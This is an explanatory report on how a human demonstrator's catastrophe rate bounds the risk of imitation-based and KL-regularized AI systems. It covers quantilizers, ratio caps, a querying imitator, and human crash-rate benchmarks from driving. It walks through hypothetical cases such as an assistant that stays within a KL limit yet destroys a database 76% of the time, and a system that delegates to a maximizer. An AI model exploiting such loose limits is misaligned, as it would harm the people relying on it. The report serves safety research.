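# How often human demonstrators cause catastrophes, and what they would do in unprecedented situations

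## What it means for an AI system to be as safe as a human

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying a person. Engineers record what the person did in many situations, train the system to predict what the person would do next, and have it act on its predictions. The method is used for ordinary tasks such as driving, but it also interests people who worry about AI causing disasters, because a system that only ever does what a careful person would do should cause disasters about as rarely as that person does.

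A related approach trains the system to score well on some objective, so that it can outperform the person, while limiting how far its behavior may drift from the person's. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) counted the leading language models of the time as examples, because developers train these models for reward and penalize departures from a model that only predicts text.

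If an AI system copies a person or stays close to how a person would behave, that supports the claim that the system is about as safe as a human. How reassuring that is depends on how often the human causes disasters and whether anyone knows that rate.

### An administrator and her copy

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to run its servers. For ten years, one experienced administrator has done the job by typing commands to restart machines, install updates, delete old files and restore backups. The company has logged every command and everything that appeared on her screen, and it trains a model on the logs.

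The administrator is the *demonstrator*, the human (or group of humans) whose behavior a system learns to copy. The assistant is the *imitator*, a system trained to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. The definition uses probabilities because the administrator does not always do the same thing. Faced with a full disk, she might delete old logs seven times in ten and add storage the other three, and a faithful copy would do each about as often. She does not need to know these numbers. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices.

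Her next command depends on more than the latest alert. If a disk fails the morning after a backup failed, she will be slower to wipe anything. The *history* is everything observed and done up to now, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history, including histories that have never occurred and that nobody has imagined.

Suppose the company wants the assistant to find faster repairs than the administrator would. It gives the assistant a score for keeping the servers running and requires it to stay close to a *reference policy*. The ideal reference policy is the administrator's own, but the company has no direct access to it, so it uses the model it trained on her logs.

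### Which catastrophe, and per what

Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, uses "catastrophe" to mean an event that people would not accept even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scores a learning method separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns if no such failure occurs, so that good ordinary performance cannot make up for a disaster.

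The probability of a catastrophe is meaningful only if someone defines "catastrophe" in advance. The definition can be arbitrary. *Trial without Error*, a 2017 paper on learning under human supervision, stipulates the catastrophes for the Atari games on which its systems were trained. In Space Invaders, for example, it is a catastrophe if the player's ship shoots its own defensive barriers. For the server assistant, let the catastrophe C be that a command destroys the customer database and every backup. The same loss caused by a flood in the data center would not count. Christiano draws a similar line. He would mark a record of events as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision based on observations it could fairly be expected to handle.

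*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead defines catastrophe by degree, because an agent can do worse than no agent at all without causing a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. Its scale runs from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent to the value of a course of events that bears no relation to what people want. The further an agent's performance falls toward that second value, the more of the benefit of past human activity it has undone. This definition suits comparisons between disasters of different sizes, but bounding the probability of a catastrophe, or counting how often people have caused one, requires an event that either happens or doesn't.

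A *catastrophe rate* is the probability of causing a specified catastrophe per stated unit of exposure, such as a command or a year. The unit makes a large difference. Suppose the administrator's rate is one in a million. If she types 200 commands a day on 220 days a year, she types 44,000 commands a year. At one in a million per command, she has slightly more than a 4% chance of destroying the database in any given year. At one in a million per year, a thousand administrators like her could work for a thousand years and the expected number of destroyed databases would be one.

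Whether safety is measured per command or per year matters again when an AI assistant takes over from the human demonstrator, because the assistant can do more work in a year than she does. If a thousand companies each install a copy that works at her pace, the copies together issue 44 million commands a year. If each copy is exactly as safe per command as she is, the expected number of destroyed databases is 44 a year.

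A subtler difficulty is *exposure*, the number of occasions on which someone could have caused the catastrophe. Most of the administrator's commands could not destroy anything. If only one command in a thousand comes from a session in which she has the right to delete backups, then a risk of one in a million per command overall is a risk of one in a thousand per command that could do the damage. An assistant that always has those rights, and behaves as she does when she has them, runs the one-in-a-thousand risk on every command.

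The best unit for measuring how often people cause a catastrophe depends on the catastrophe. A rate per mile suits driving, because drivers are exposed to the risk more or less continuously. A rate per person-year suits deliberate crimes that almost anyone could commit. For harm that only a few people are ever in a position to do, the useful figure is the rate per decision by someone able to do it. A rate per member of the population will look reassuringly small mainly because most people never get the chance.

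### The multiplicative bound

Many safety guarantees for systems that stay close to a human take, or can be turned into, the form

$$P_{\text{system}}(C) \le k \times P_{\text{human}}(C).$$

Under a *multiplicative bound*, the catastrophe C is at most k times as likely under the system as under the reference policy, which here is the human's. Both probabilities must refer to the same event and the same unit. With k = 1, the system is no more likely than the human to cause C. With k = 100, a human rate of one in a million allows the system a rate of one in ten thousand. Many companies might accept that rate per year, but the same rate per command, at 44,000 commands a year, would allow more than four destroyed databases annually on average.

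*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by Jessica Taylor, describes a system called a quantilizer, which provides a basis for the factor of 100. One version ranks the actions a human might take by how well they are expected to score, then picks at random from the best 1%, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. Discarding 99% of the probability makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as it was, so the expected harm from relying on the system is at most 100 times that from relying on the human distribution.

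Limiting the factor by which a probability may rise distinguishes between changes that a limit in percentage points would treat as about equal. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from one in a billion to 1% are both about one percentage point, but the first doubles the probability and the second multiplies it by ten million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, who make this comparison, argue that the second rise should worry people far more, because humans already keep truly devastating events well below a 1% chance, and an event that the demonstrator almost never causes may be rare for a very good reason.

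### Close on average, or close everywhere

Developers more often limit an average. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a system with policy π, a reference policy β and a history h, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\beta(a \mid h)}.$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the system's probability for each action and the reference probability, weighting each action by how often the system takes it. It is zero when the policies match. Cohen and colleagues (2024) interpret it in terms of evidence. If the assistant types a stream of commands, and an observer doesn't know whether the assistant or the administrator typed them, the KL divergence is the expected amount of evidence the observer would get that it was the assistant. Their formula covers a whole sequence of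 actions and takes the worst case over what the system might observe along the way.

An average can hide important differences in how the assistant departs from the administrator on a single command. The assistant might prefer one of two equally good text editors when she picks evenly between them. Or it might be far more likely than she is to destroy the database, but otherwise divide its choices as she does.

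| Departure from the administrator | KL divergence | Largest probability ratio | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens one editor 70% of the time instead of 50% | 0.082 | 1.4 | 20 percentage points |
| Destroys the database 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 10,000 | 1 percentage point |

The KL divergence is the same for both changes to three decimal places (using natural logarithms). A company that used this measure to allow the harmless change of editor would also have allowed a ten-thousand-fold rise in the catastrophe rate.

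The last column shows the total variation distance, which is an even worse measure because it makes the change of editor look twenty times as large as the other. KL divergence at least becomes infinite when a system gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prefer it to total variation partly for that reason.

The alternative is to cap every ratio, requiring π(a | h) ≤ α β(a | h) for every action a and history h. A cap of α = 100 would permit the change of editor and limit the probability of destroying the database to one in ten thousand per command. This limit covers all destructive commands together, because if each is at most 100 times as likely as before, so is their total probability. The cap also limits the KL divergence to at most log α, because the divergence is an average of log ratios, none of which can exceed log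 α. As the table shows, a limit on the KL divergence does not cap every ratio.

One weakness of caps is that they compound. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) studies a system that starts from a "safe" base policy and learns to do a task better. If each action's ratio is at most α, the probability of breaking a safety rule over T actions can rise by a factor of up to α to the power T. If the assistant is 1% more likely than the administrator to issue any given command, the factor is about 21,000 after a thousand commands. Keeping it to 100 would require a cap of about 1.0046 on each command. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their bound always becomes trivial for long enough runs.

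### What the bound leaves open

Before *SPoRt* can state any number for the new system, it needs an estimate of how often the base policy breaks the rule. Cloete and colleagues get this by running that policy many times and counting the violations. This is tedious but feasible with a machine, whereas nobody can run a human administrator through ten thousand independent copies of the same year.

Some papers assume the rate of unsafe human actions rather than measure it. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) concerns a human expert who supervises a learning driver and takes over when it is about to act unsafely. The proof that training stays safe assumes that the expert's chance of an unsafe action at each step is below some small value in all states. This covers both how often the expert acts unsafely in ordinary driving and whether that chance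 stays small in situations the expert has never faced.

One question is how large P_human(C) is. If the administrator's rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the same factor of 100 gives one in ten, and the company could not have discovered the higher rate from the mathematics. Her rate also has to include everything that could lead her to type the command, such as a slip at three in the morning or a grudge against her employer.

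The other question is whether P_human(C) has a value at all in the assistant's situation. Suppose the assistant does so well that a government puts it in charge of every hospital network in the country, and it then faces an attack that would spread within milliseconds. No administrator has held that position. Cohen and colleagues call an event unprecedented if it has not happened in the history so far. Here an *unprecedented situation* means a history containing a kind of event that no demonstrator has met. This causes no formal problem, because Cohen, Hutter and Nanda define the demonstrator's policy for every finite history, including this one. It is much less clear whether any fact about the actual woman determines what that policy is here. We could test her by giving her control, but she cannot type a command in a millisecond, and a single trial would show only which action she took,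 not how probable it was.

It is easy to confuse how often humans cause catastrophes with what they would do in unprecedented situations. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. This might mean that humans very rarely do such things, or that no human has ever been in a position to.

Both questions are about the human demonstrator. Whether the imitator has learned her behavior accurately is a separate question, and it matters however safe she is. Suppose she destroys the database once in a million commands, but the model trained on her logs assigns that a probability of one in a thousand. A system held to within a factor of 100 of the model may then destroy it as often as once in ten commands. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues distinguish the trusted human's policy, the learned base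 policy and the policy that the system finally follows. They show that the system's policy and the human's can each be close to the base policy in KL divergence while the system's is infinitely far from the human's. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume in their guarantees that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, but they concede that there will always be some mismatch between a computational model and a real person.

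More data and better training can shrink that mismatch, but they don't lower the administrator's own rate of causing catastrophes, which a perfect copy would reproduce. If nothing determines what she would do in charge of a nation's hospitals, no amount of training can make the assistant predict it accurately.

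## How the human's catastrophe rate enters the formal guarantees

Here r is the probability that the human causes the catastrophe C, and p is the probability that the system does. Several mathematical results give an upper limit on p in terms of r, but none of them gives the value of r itself. How much a small r lowers the limit depends heavily on the restriction the system is under. If r is one in a million, the limit on p can be one in ten thousand or three in four, or there may be no limit at all.

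### Sampling from the human's better actions

The simplest case is a single decision. Suppose the server's disk is full, and the company scores each possible command by how much space it would free. To build a quantilizer that draws on the best-scoring fraction q of what the administrator might do, the company starts with the probability β(a) that she would choose each command a. It ranks the commands by score and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to q. If the last command would push the total past q, the company keeps only enough of its probability to reach q. It then divides the kept probabilities by q, so that the new probabilities Q(a) add up to one.

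No command can become more than 1/q times as likely in this process. Let c(a) be the harm that command a does on average, where harm is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\beta(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the administrator's. If the harm c(a) from command a is the probability that a causes C, this bound becomes p ≤ r/q, where p and r are the probabilities that the quantilizer and the administrator, respectively, cause C. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the same bound applies to harms the company forgot to list.

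The worst case can easily occur, because deleting the database and every backup frees the most space and therefore ranks first. If the administrator does this once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it once in ten thousand times, and one with q = 0.000001 does it every time. Her catastrophe rate therefore limits how selective the system can safely be, and a company that doesn't know the rate can't tell whether its choice of q is safe.

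MIRI reports that Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, also proved that no other strategy with the same protection gets a better expected score. Protection against every possible harm includes protection against a harm that only one command causes, so no command may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the human. Within that limit, a system gets the best expected score by choosing the highest-scoring commands as often as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

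The post *when to use quantilization* splits the value of an action into the score that the designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out, and it assumes that the demonstrator's expected hidden loss is some number k. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is then at most k/q. The argument for assuming a modest k is that people who write down a goal may overlook many possible failures, but they should not overlook the ones they often commit themselves. This is plausible for frequent mistakes, but much weaker for a mistake that someone makes once in a million commands, because she may never have seen herself make it.

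The same post also considers hidden effects that can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. In that case only exact copying (q = 1) has a guarantee, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 throws away 99% of what the human does, perhaps including some habit whose value nobody noticed.

The choice of reference distribution also affects whether a system delegates to a maximizer. A system that only has to do well enough might do so by building a second system that maximizes the score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre by the standards of the reference distribution. But if that distribution is based on an administrator who would readily install an automated optimizer to manage her disks, delegating isn't bizarre, and her catastrophe rate has to include any catastrophes the optimizer would cause.

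### How small departures compound

An administrator makes thousands of decisions, and a quantilizer that treats each one separately soon loses its guarantee. With q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of six commands a million times as likely as it would be if the administrator were choosing. A quantilizer could instead sample once from the administrator's possible full years of actions, which would keep the factor at ten, but this would require probabilities for entire years of her work.

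*SPoRt* keeps the decisions separate and caps the ratio for each one at some α only slightly above 1. The probability of a whole run of T steps is the probability of its starting point, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the world's response. The starting point and the world are the same for both policies, so they cancel when one divides the new policy's probability for the run by the old one's. What remains is T ratios, none of them above α. Every run is thus at most α to the power T times as likely as before, and so is the total probability of all the runs in which something goes wrong:

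$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}} = \varepsilon_{\text{base}} \times \alpha^{T}.$$

Here ε_base is an upper limit on the base policy's probability of breaking the safety rule in one run, and ε_task is the resulting limit for the new policy. With α = 1.1 and T = 100, the limit grows by a factor of about 13,800, so a base limit of one in a million becomes about 1.4%. The limit passes 100% after 145 steps, and the administrator types that many commands in less than a working day.

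The compounding can actually happen. Suppose a disaster happens only if someone skips the nightly backup twenty nights in a row, and the administrator skips it at random on half of all nights. Her chance of skipping any given twenty nights in a row is just under one in a million. An assistant that skips it on 55% of nights stays within a cap of 1.1 times her probability for each action, but its chance of skipping all twenty is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times hers.

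For a catastrophe that takes a single command, a stronger assumption about the human prevents the compounding. Suppose the administrator's chance of typing a destructive command next is at most ρ after *every* possible history. A system with ratio cap α then has at most an αρ chance of doing so at each command, and at most an αρT chance over T commands. If ρ is one in a hundred million, the administrator has at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database over 100 commands. A system with α = 1.1 has at most a 1.1-in-a-million chance, compared with the 1.4% allowed by the general formula.

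All of that difference comes from histories in which the administrator is more dangerous than usual. She seldom gets into them, so they barely affect her overall rate, but the system may get into them more often. Her logs can support an estimate of her overall rate, but not the claim that the rate stays low after histories she has never met. Stopping the bound from growing so fast requires assuming that it does. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* makes the same kind of assumption about its expert driver.

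Even establishing the overall rate takes many runs. Cloete and colleagues run the base policy N times. If no run breaks the rule, they conclude with confidence 1 − β that the probability of a violation is at most ε, where β = (1 − ε)^N. At 95% confidence, a limit of one in a million requires about three million clean runs. At 440 runs of 100 commands a year, the administrator would need about 6,800 years. Ten thousand clean runs lower the limit only to 0.03%, and multiplying that by 13,800 gives a number greater than one.

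The theorem also covers a system that works in different conditions from the base policy, provided that the new starting conditions and the world's new responses also satisfy a ratio cap. If the assistant starts out in charge of a country's hospital networks, and the administrator never started there, no finite cap exists. Her record on the company's servers then puts no limit on the assistant's catastrophe rate, however small her own rate was.

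### How much a KL limit allows

A limit on the KL divergence also implies a limit on p, although a much weaker one. An observer who learns only whether C happened cannot get more evidence about which policy is acting than one who sees everything. So if the KL divergence over the whole period is at most K, the divergence between the two yes-or-no outcomes is at most K too:

$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} \;\le\; K.$$

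The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the most that the limit allows. A simpler and slightly looser bound is p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/r), which depends on the human's rate r only through its logarithm.

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. For K = 10 nats and r = one in a million, the largest permitted p is about 0.76. The table compares this with the largest permitted p for other human rates, a tighter KL limit, and a ratio cap on whole histories. The cap is e^10, or about 22,000, because any system that stays within it has a KL divergence of at most 10 nats.

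| Human rate r | Largest p if no history is more than 22,000 times as likely | Largest p with KL at most 10 nats | Largest p with KL at most 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | no limit | no limit | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 76% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0022% | 52% | 5.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000022% | 39% | 4.3% |

If the company replaces its administrator with someone a million times safer, r falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. The limit on p then falls by a factor of a million under the ratio cap, but only from 76% to 39% under the KL limit of 10 nats.

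An assistant can actually reach these figures. If a single command is enough to cause the catastrophe, an assistant can type it with probability 0.76 and otherwise do exactly what the administrator does when she is not destroying the database. Its KL divergence from her is then 10 nats. A KL limit can leave the catastrophe possible, but it doesn't push the assistant toward it, so the danger depends on whether destroying the database would raise the assistant's score.

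An allowance of 10 nats is not especially large, because KL divergences add up over a sequence of commands. The harmless change of text editor adds 0.082 nats each time the assistant opens one, so about 120 such choices use up 10 nats. A company that allowed an average of 0.00023 nats per command would allow 10 nats over the administrator's 44,000 commands a year. If the reference policy is a learned model of the administrator, r is the model's catastrophe rate instead of hers.

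### An imitator that hands over when its models disagree

Quantilizers and ratio caps take the human's probabilities as given. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study an imitator that has to learn them while it acts, in a world that never resets. The imitator makes a *query*, which hands the choice of action at that step to the real demonstrator, whenever its hypotheses about her conflict.

The imitator begins with a finite or countably infinite list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted her action well gain weight. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights, because they are not evidence about her.

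At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight and includes a model in the top set if its weight is at least a fraction τ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. (The paper calls this threshold α, but this report uses α for ratio caps.) A smaller τ lets more models in, up to 1/τ. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator makes a query.

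Suppose three models of the administrator are in the top set when the disk fills up:

| | Deletes old logs | Adds storage |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% |
| Model C | 90% | 10% |
| Imitator acts by itself | 60% | 10% |

The remaining 30% is the query probability, θ. If model A is the true one, the administrator deletes the logs 70% of the time when she gets the choice, so the overall chance that they are deleted is 60% + 30% × 70% = 81%, or 1.16 times her own 70%. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator alone.

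Taking the minimum matters most for rare and terrible actions. Suppose the administrator would destroy the database once in a million commands, but model C assigns this a probability of one in a thousand. If an imitator averaged its models, its estimate would include some of model C's error. If the true model is in the top set, the minimum is at most one in a million, however wrong the other models are. The total stays below two in a million even after adding the chance that the administrator destroys the database herself during a query.

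The paper's theorems depend on the number of available actions |A| and on the prior weight w of the true model. Theorem 1 limits how much querying there can be:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\le\; s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\tau^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum over all time is finite, the query probability has to shrink toward zero, although queries need never stop completely. Theorem 2 states that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − τ/w. Call this event E. Theorem 5 then limits the probability that the bad event C happens within t steps while E also holds:

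$$P_{\text{imitator}}(C \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27\,r} - 3\log\log\!\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,r^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

The human's catastrophe rate r appears only inside logarithms, as it does under a KL limit. The bound on the imitator goes to zero as r does, but only about as fast as 1/(log(1/r))³.

A simple multiple of r would be a better bound, but the proof shows why there isn't one. A history can gain a factor of up to 1 + θ at each step, so histories with a lot of querying are the dangerous ones. Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and a very unlikely bad event might consist of just those histories where the imitator queries far more than usual. The smaller r is, the more unrepresentative the event can be.

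Theorems 1 and 2 assume only *realizability*, while Theorem 5 also assumes *fairness*. Realizability means that the true demonstrator policy is among the hypotheses the imitator considers. Fairness means that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Fairness fails, for example, if the administrator's colleagues double-check her commands but let the assistant's run unchecked, because the same commands can then lead to different events.

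### Putting numbers into the theorem

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no worked value for the limit in Theorem 5, so the figures here are this report's own, calculated from their formulas. With two available actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, τ = 0.01 and a run of 1,000 steps, s is 2 × 1,000,000 × 252, or 504 million.

Under Theorem 1, the imitator could therefore hand all of its first 504 million commands to the administrator without violating the limit. At her pace, that is more than 11,000 years of work. In the paper's one simulation, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of her and queried her on about 487 of 32,768 steps, averaged across 20 runs, and no client quit. So the limit on querying can be extremely pessimistic, but 20 runs are too few to learn anything about events with a probability of one in a million.

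The limit in Theorem 5 drops below 1 only when the human's catastrophe rate r is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)), which is about e^(−79,581), or 10^(−34,562). Bringing the limit down to one in a thousand would take a rate of about e^(−795,800). Both values are far below any human rate that anyone could measure.

Over 1,000 steps, a cruder argument gives a far weaker requirement on r than Theorem 5 does, though it is just as useless in practice. The query probability never exceeds one, so each step at most doubles a history's probability while the true model is in the top set. After 1,000 steps the factor is at most 2^1,000, which gives a limit below 1 once r is under about 10^(−301). With these settings, Theorem 5's requirement becomes the weaker one only after about 1.5 billion steps.

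Theorem 5 doesn't cover the case where E fails and the true model drops out of the top set. With τ = 0.01 and w = 0.1, this case has a probability of up to 10%, so even with an almost perfectly safe human, the company could only limit the total chance of catastrophe to about 10%. Setting τ to one in ten million would cut the limit on this case's probability to one in a million, but Theorem 5 would then require a human catastrophe rate of about e^(−8 billion).

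A prior weight of 0.1 on the true model is generous. In one of the paper's examples, the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. If describing the administrator takes 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text, the true model starts with a weight of about 2 to the power −1,000. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest raising this weight by letting the imitator watch the demonstrator before it acts. They argue informally that the weight rises quickly if most wrong models soon make wrong predictions, but slowly if many models agree with the true one nearly all the time. Progress is slow for models that differ only in what the administrator would do in a rare emergency, because they fit years of ordinary logs equally well. When the emergency comes, the disagreement between these models should lead the imitator to query her, which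 helps only if she is available and knows what to do.

The theorem still shows that, for runs of any fixed length, the upper bound on the conservative imitator's risk falls as the human becomes safer, with no floor except the chance that E fails. This holds without resets, without a maximum size for the disaster, and without any assumption that the demonstrator behaves predictably. By contrast, an ordinary imitator that is wrong about one action in a thousand might destroy the database every time it errs, and replacing the administrator with a more careful one would not prevent this. The theorem is a reason to build imitators that underestimate probabilities and query under disagreement, but it can't certify a catastrophe rate for one.

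The stronger assumption about the human that stops ratio caps from compounding also helps here. If the administrator's chance of typing a destructive command is at most one in a million after every history, the imitator's chance is at most two in a million per command while the true model is in the top set. Over 1,000 commands, the imitator's chance of typing at least one destructive command is at most 0.2% plus the chance that the true model drops out of the top set. This bound follows from an inequality in the paper's proof. The assumption replaces an astronomically small overall rate with a believable one, but that rate has to hold in every situation, including ones no administrator has ever been in.

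Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say the main weaknesses of their results are that the model class must contain the truth and that the threshold must be chosen well. They call the first requirement, realizability, infeasible in many real contexts. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, then the imitator rarely causes it too, but they leave this for others to prove. Choosing the threshold means estimating the prior weight of the true model, and they can offer no general guidance on how to do that. They also don't know whether the steep dependence on the threshold can be improved.

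### When the human would never do it

If r is exactly zero, the size of the allowance doesn't matter, because r/q and rα^T are both zero. Any finite KL limit also forces p to be zero, because the left side of the KL inequality is infinite for any p above zero. A limit of 10 nats, which allows a 39% chance of catastrophe when r is one in a trillion, allows none when r is zero. The conservative imitator also keeps the probability at zero, as long as the true model stays in the top set.

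The guarantees are weakest for actions that the demonstrator never takes, if the system is free to take them. *When to use quantilization* points out that a strategy that gives any probability to such an action has no upper limit on its hidden losses, because the action could cause harm of any size without that harm ever showing up in the demonstrations.

An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. An administrator who destroys the database once per million commands, on average, has a 64% chance of getting through ten years and 440,000 commands without doing it. Her sincere belief that she never would is evidence about what she intends, but she could still enter any command available to her by mistake.

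A person's catastrophe rate r is most clearly zero when she is unable to cause the catastrophe. If the administrator has no password for the backup servers, she can't delete the backups, so her rate is zero. That zero results from her access rights, and it applies to the assistant only if the assistant lacks the password too. Once the company gives the assistant the password, the relevant r is the probability that the administrator would delete the backups if she had it, and her logs contain no occasion when she had it.

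## Records of human error in routine high-stakes work

Nobody knows the human catastrophe rate r for most jobs, but governments and employers have counted both harm and exposure in a few jobs for decades. These records mostly cover accidents, so they provide little evidence about deliberate harm.

### Deaths per mile

Driving has one of the largest records. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) that 16,750 people died in crashes from January to June 2026. That is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 98 million miles. Its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) put the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles.

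This rate depends on which deaths it includes. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gave a rate of 1.12 for the same six months. The council, a nonprofit, includes deaths on private roads, as the trucking magazine Land Line explained in *Driving was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025* (2026).

Deaths per mile measures the whole road system, so a rate for drivers has to count the drivers involved in crashes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) counted them by age, using US data from 2014 and 2015.

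| Driver's age | Police-reported crashes per 100 million miles | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 1,432 | 3.75 |
| 20–24 | 572 | 2.15 |
| 40–49 | 314 | 1.12 |
| 60–69 | 241 | 1.04 |
| 80 and over | 432 | 3.85 |

Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about six times as often per mile as people in their sixties. The oldest drivers have the highest rate of fatal crashes, mainly because they are frail and so more likely to die. They kill people outside their own vehicles only about 22% more often per mile than drivers aged 30 to 59. The table counts every driver in a crash, including those who did nothing wrong, so it overstates how often drivers cause crashes.

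At the average rate for her age group, a driver in her forties who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one fatal crash in about 7,400 years, so a clean record can't show whether she is safer or more dangerous than the group.

Human crash rates vary with place and time about as much as with age. On the surface streets that Waymo's driverless taxis use, human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, according to figures Waymo publishes. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) found that between midnight and 4 a.m. human rates are 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on how severe a crash has to be to count. Some of that increase comes from darkness and some from who is driving at that hour, and a rate per mile doesn't separate the two.

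### Building a human benchmark for driverless cars

Waymo's researchers put a lot of work into building a human crash rate for a fair comparison with its cars. Their latest peer-reviewed study, Kusano et al. (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The company now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

The researchers start with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

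They then weight the human crash rate in each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2.

The last correction is for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars record every contact, but human drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so each reported crash represents about 1.47 real ones. With this correction, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries, 0.21 per million miles, doesn't include this correction. Waymo's rate is 0.01.

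The published benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that humans driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, accounts for unreported crashes without estimating how many drivers hide. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They thought this likely or possible for only 22%. On this basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The study is a preprint and its judgments are subjective, but it reaches a similar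 conclusion.

All of these benchmarks are averages that include drunk and distracted drivers. Someone choosing a demonstrator would pick a better driver than average. In other research, Waymo compares its system with a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

National data allow a rough estimate of how much sobriety alone lowers the death rate. Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) reports that 30% of US road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. If impaired drivers cover between 1% and 5% of all miles (an assumption), then crashes with no impaired driver kill between 0.72 and 0.75 people per 100 million sober miles, compared with 1.02 per 100 million miles overall. Choosing a sober demonstrator would therefore lower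 the rate by a little under 30%. That reduction is useful but very small compared with the increase from a quantilizer that samples from the best 1%, which may raise the rate by a factor of 100.

### Error rates per opportunity

At an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 98 million miles is about one per 12 billion seconds of driving. During nearly all of those seconds, the driver has no opportunity to kill anyone, so the figure doesn't show how likely a driver is to make a mistake when one could be fatal.

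To estimate the risk of a meltdown, nuclear engineers combine the chances that pumps, valves and power supplies fail with the chance that the operators fail to do something necessary. Estimating the chance of operator failure is called *human reliability analysis*. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them.

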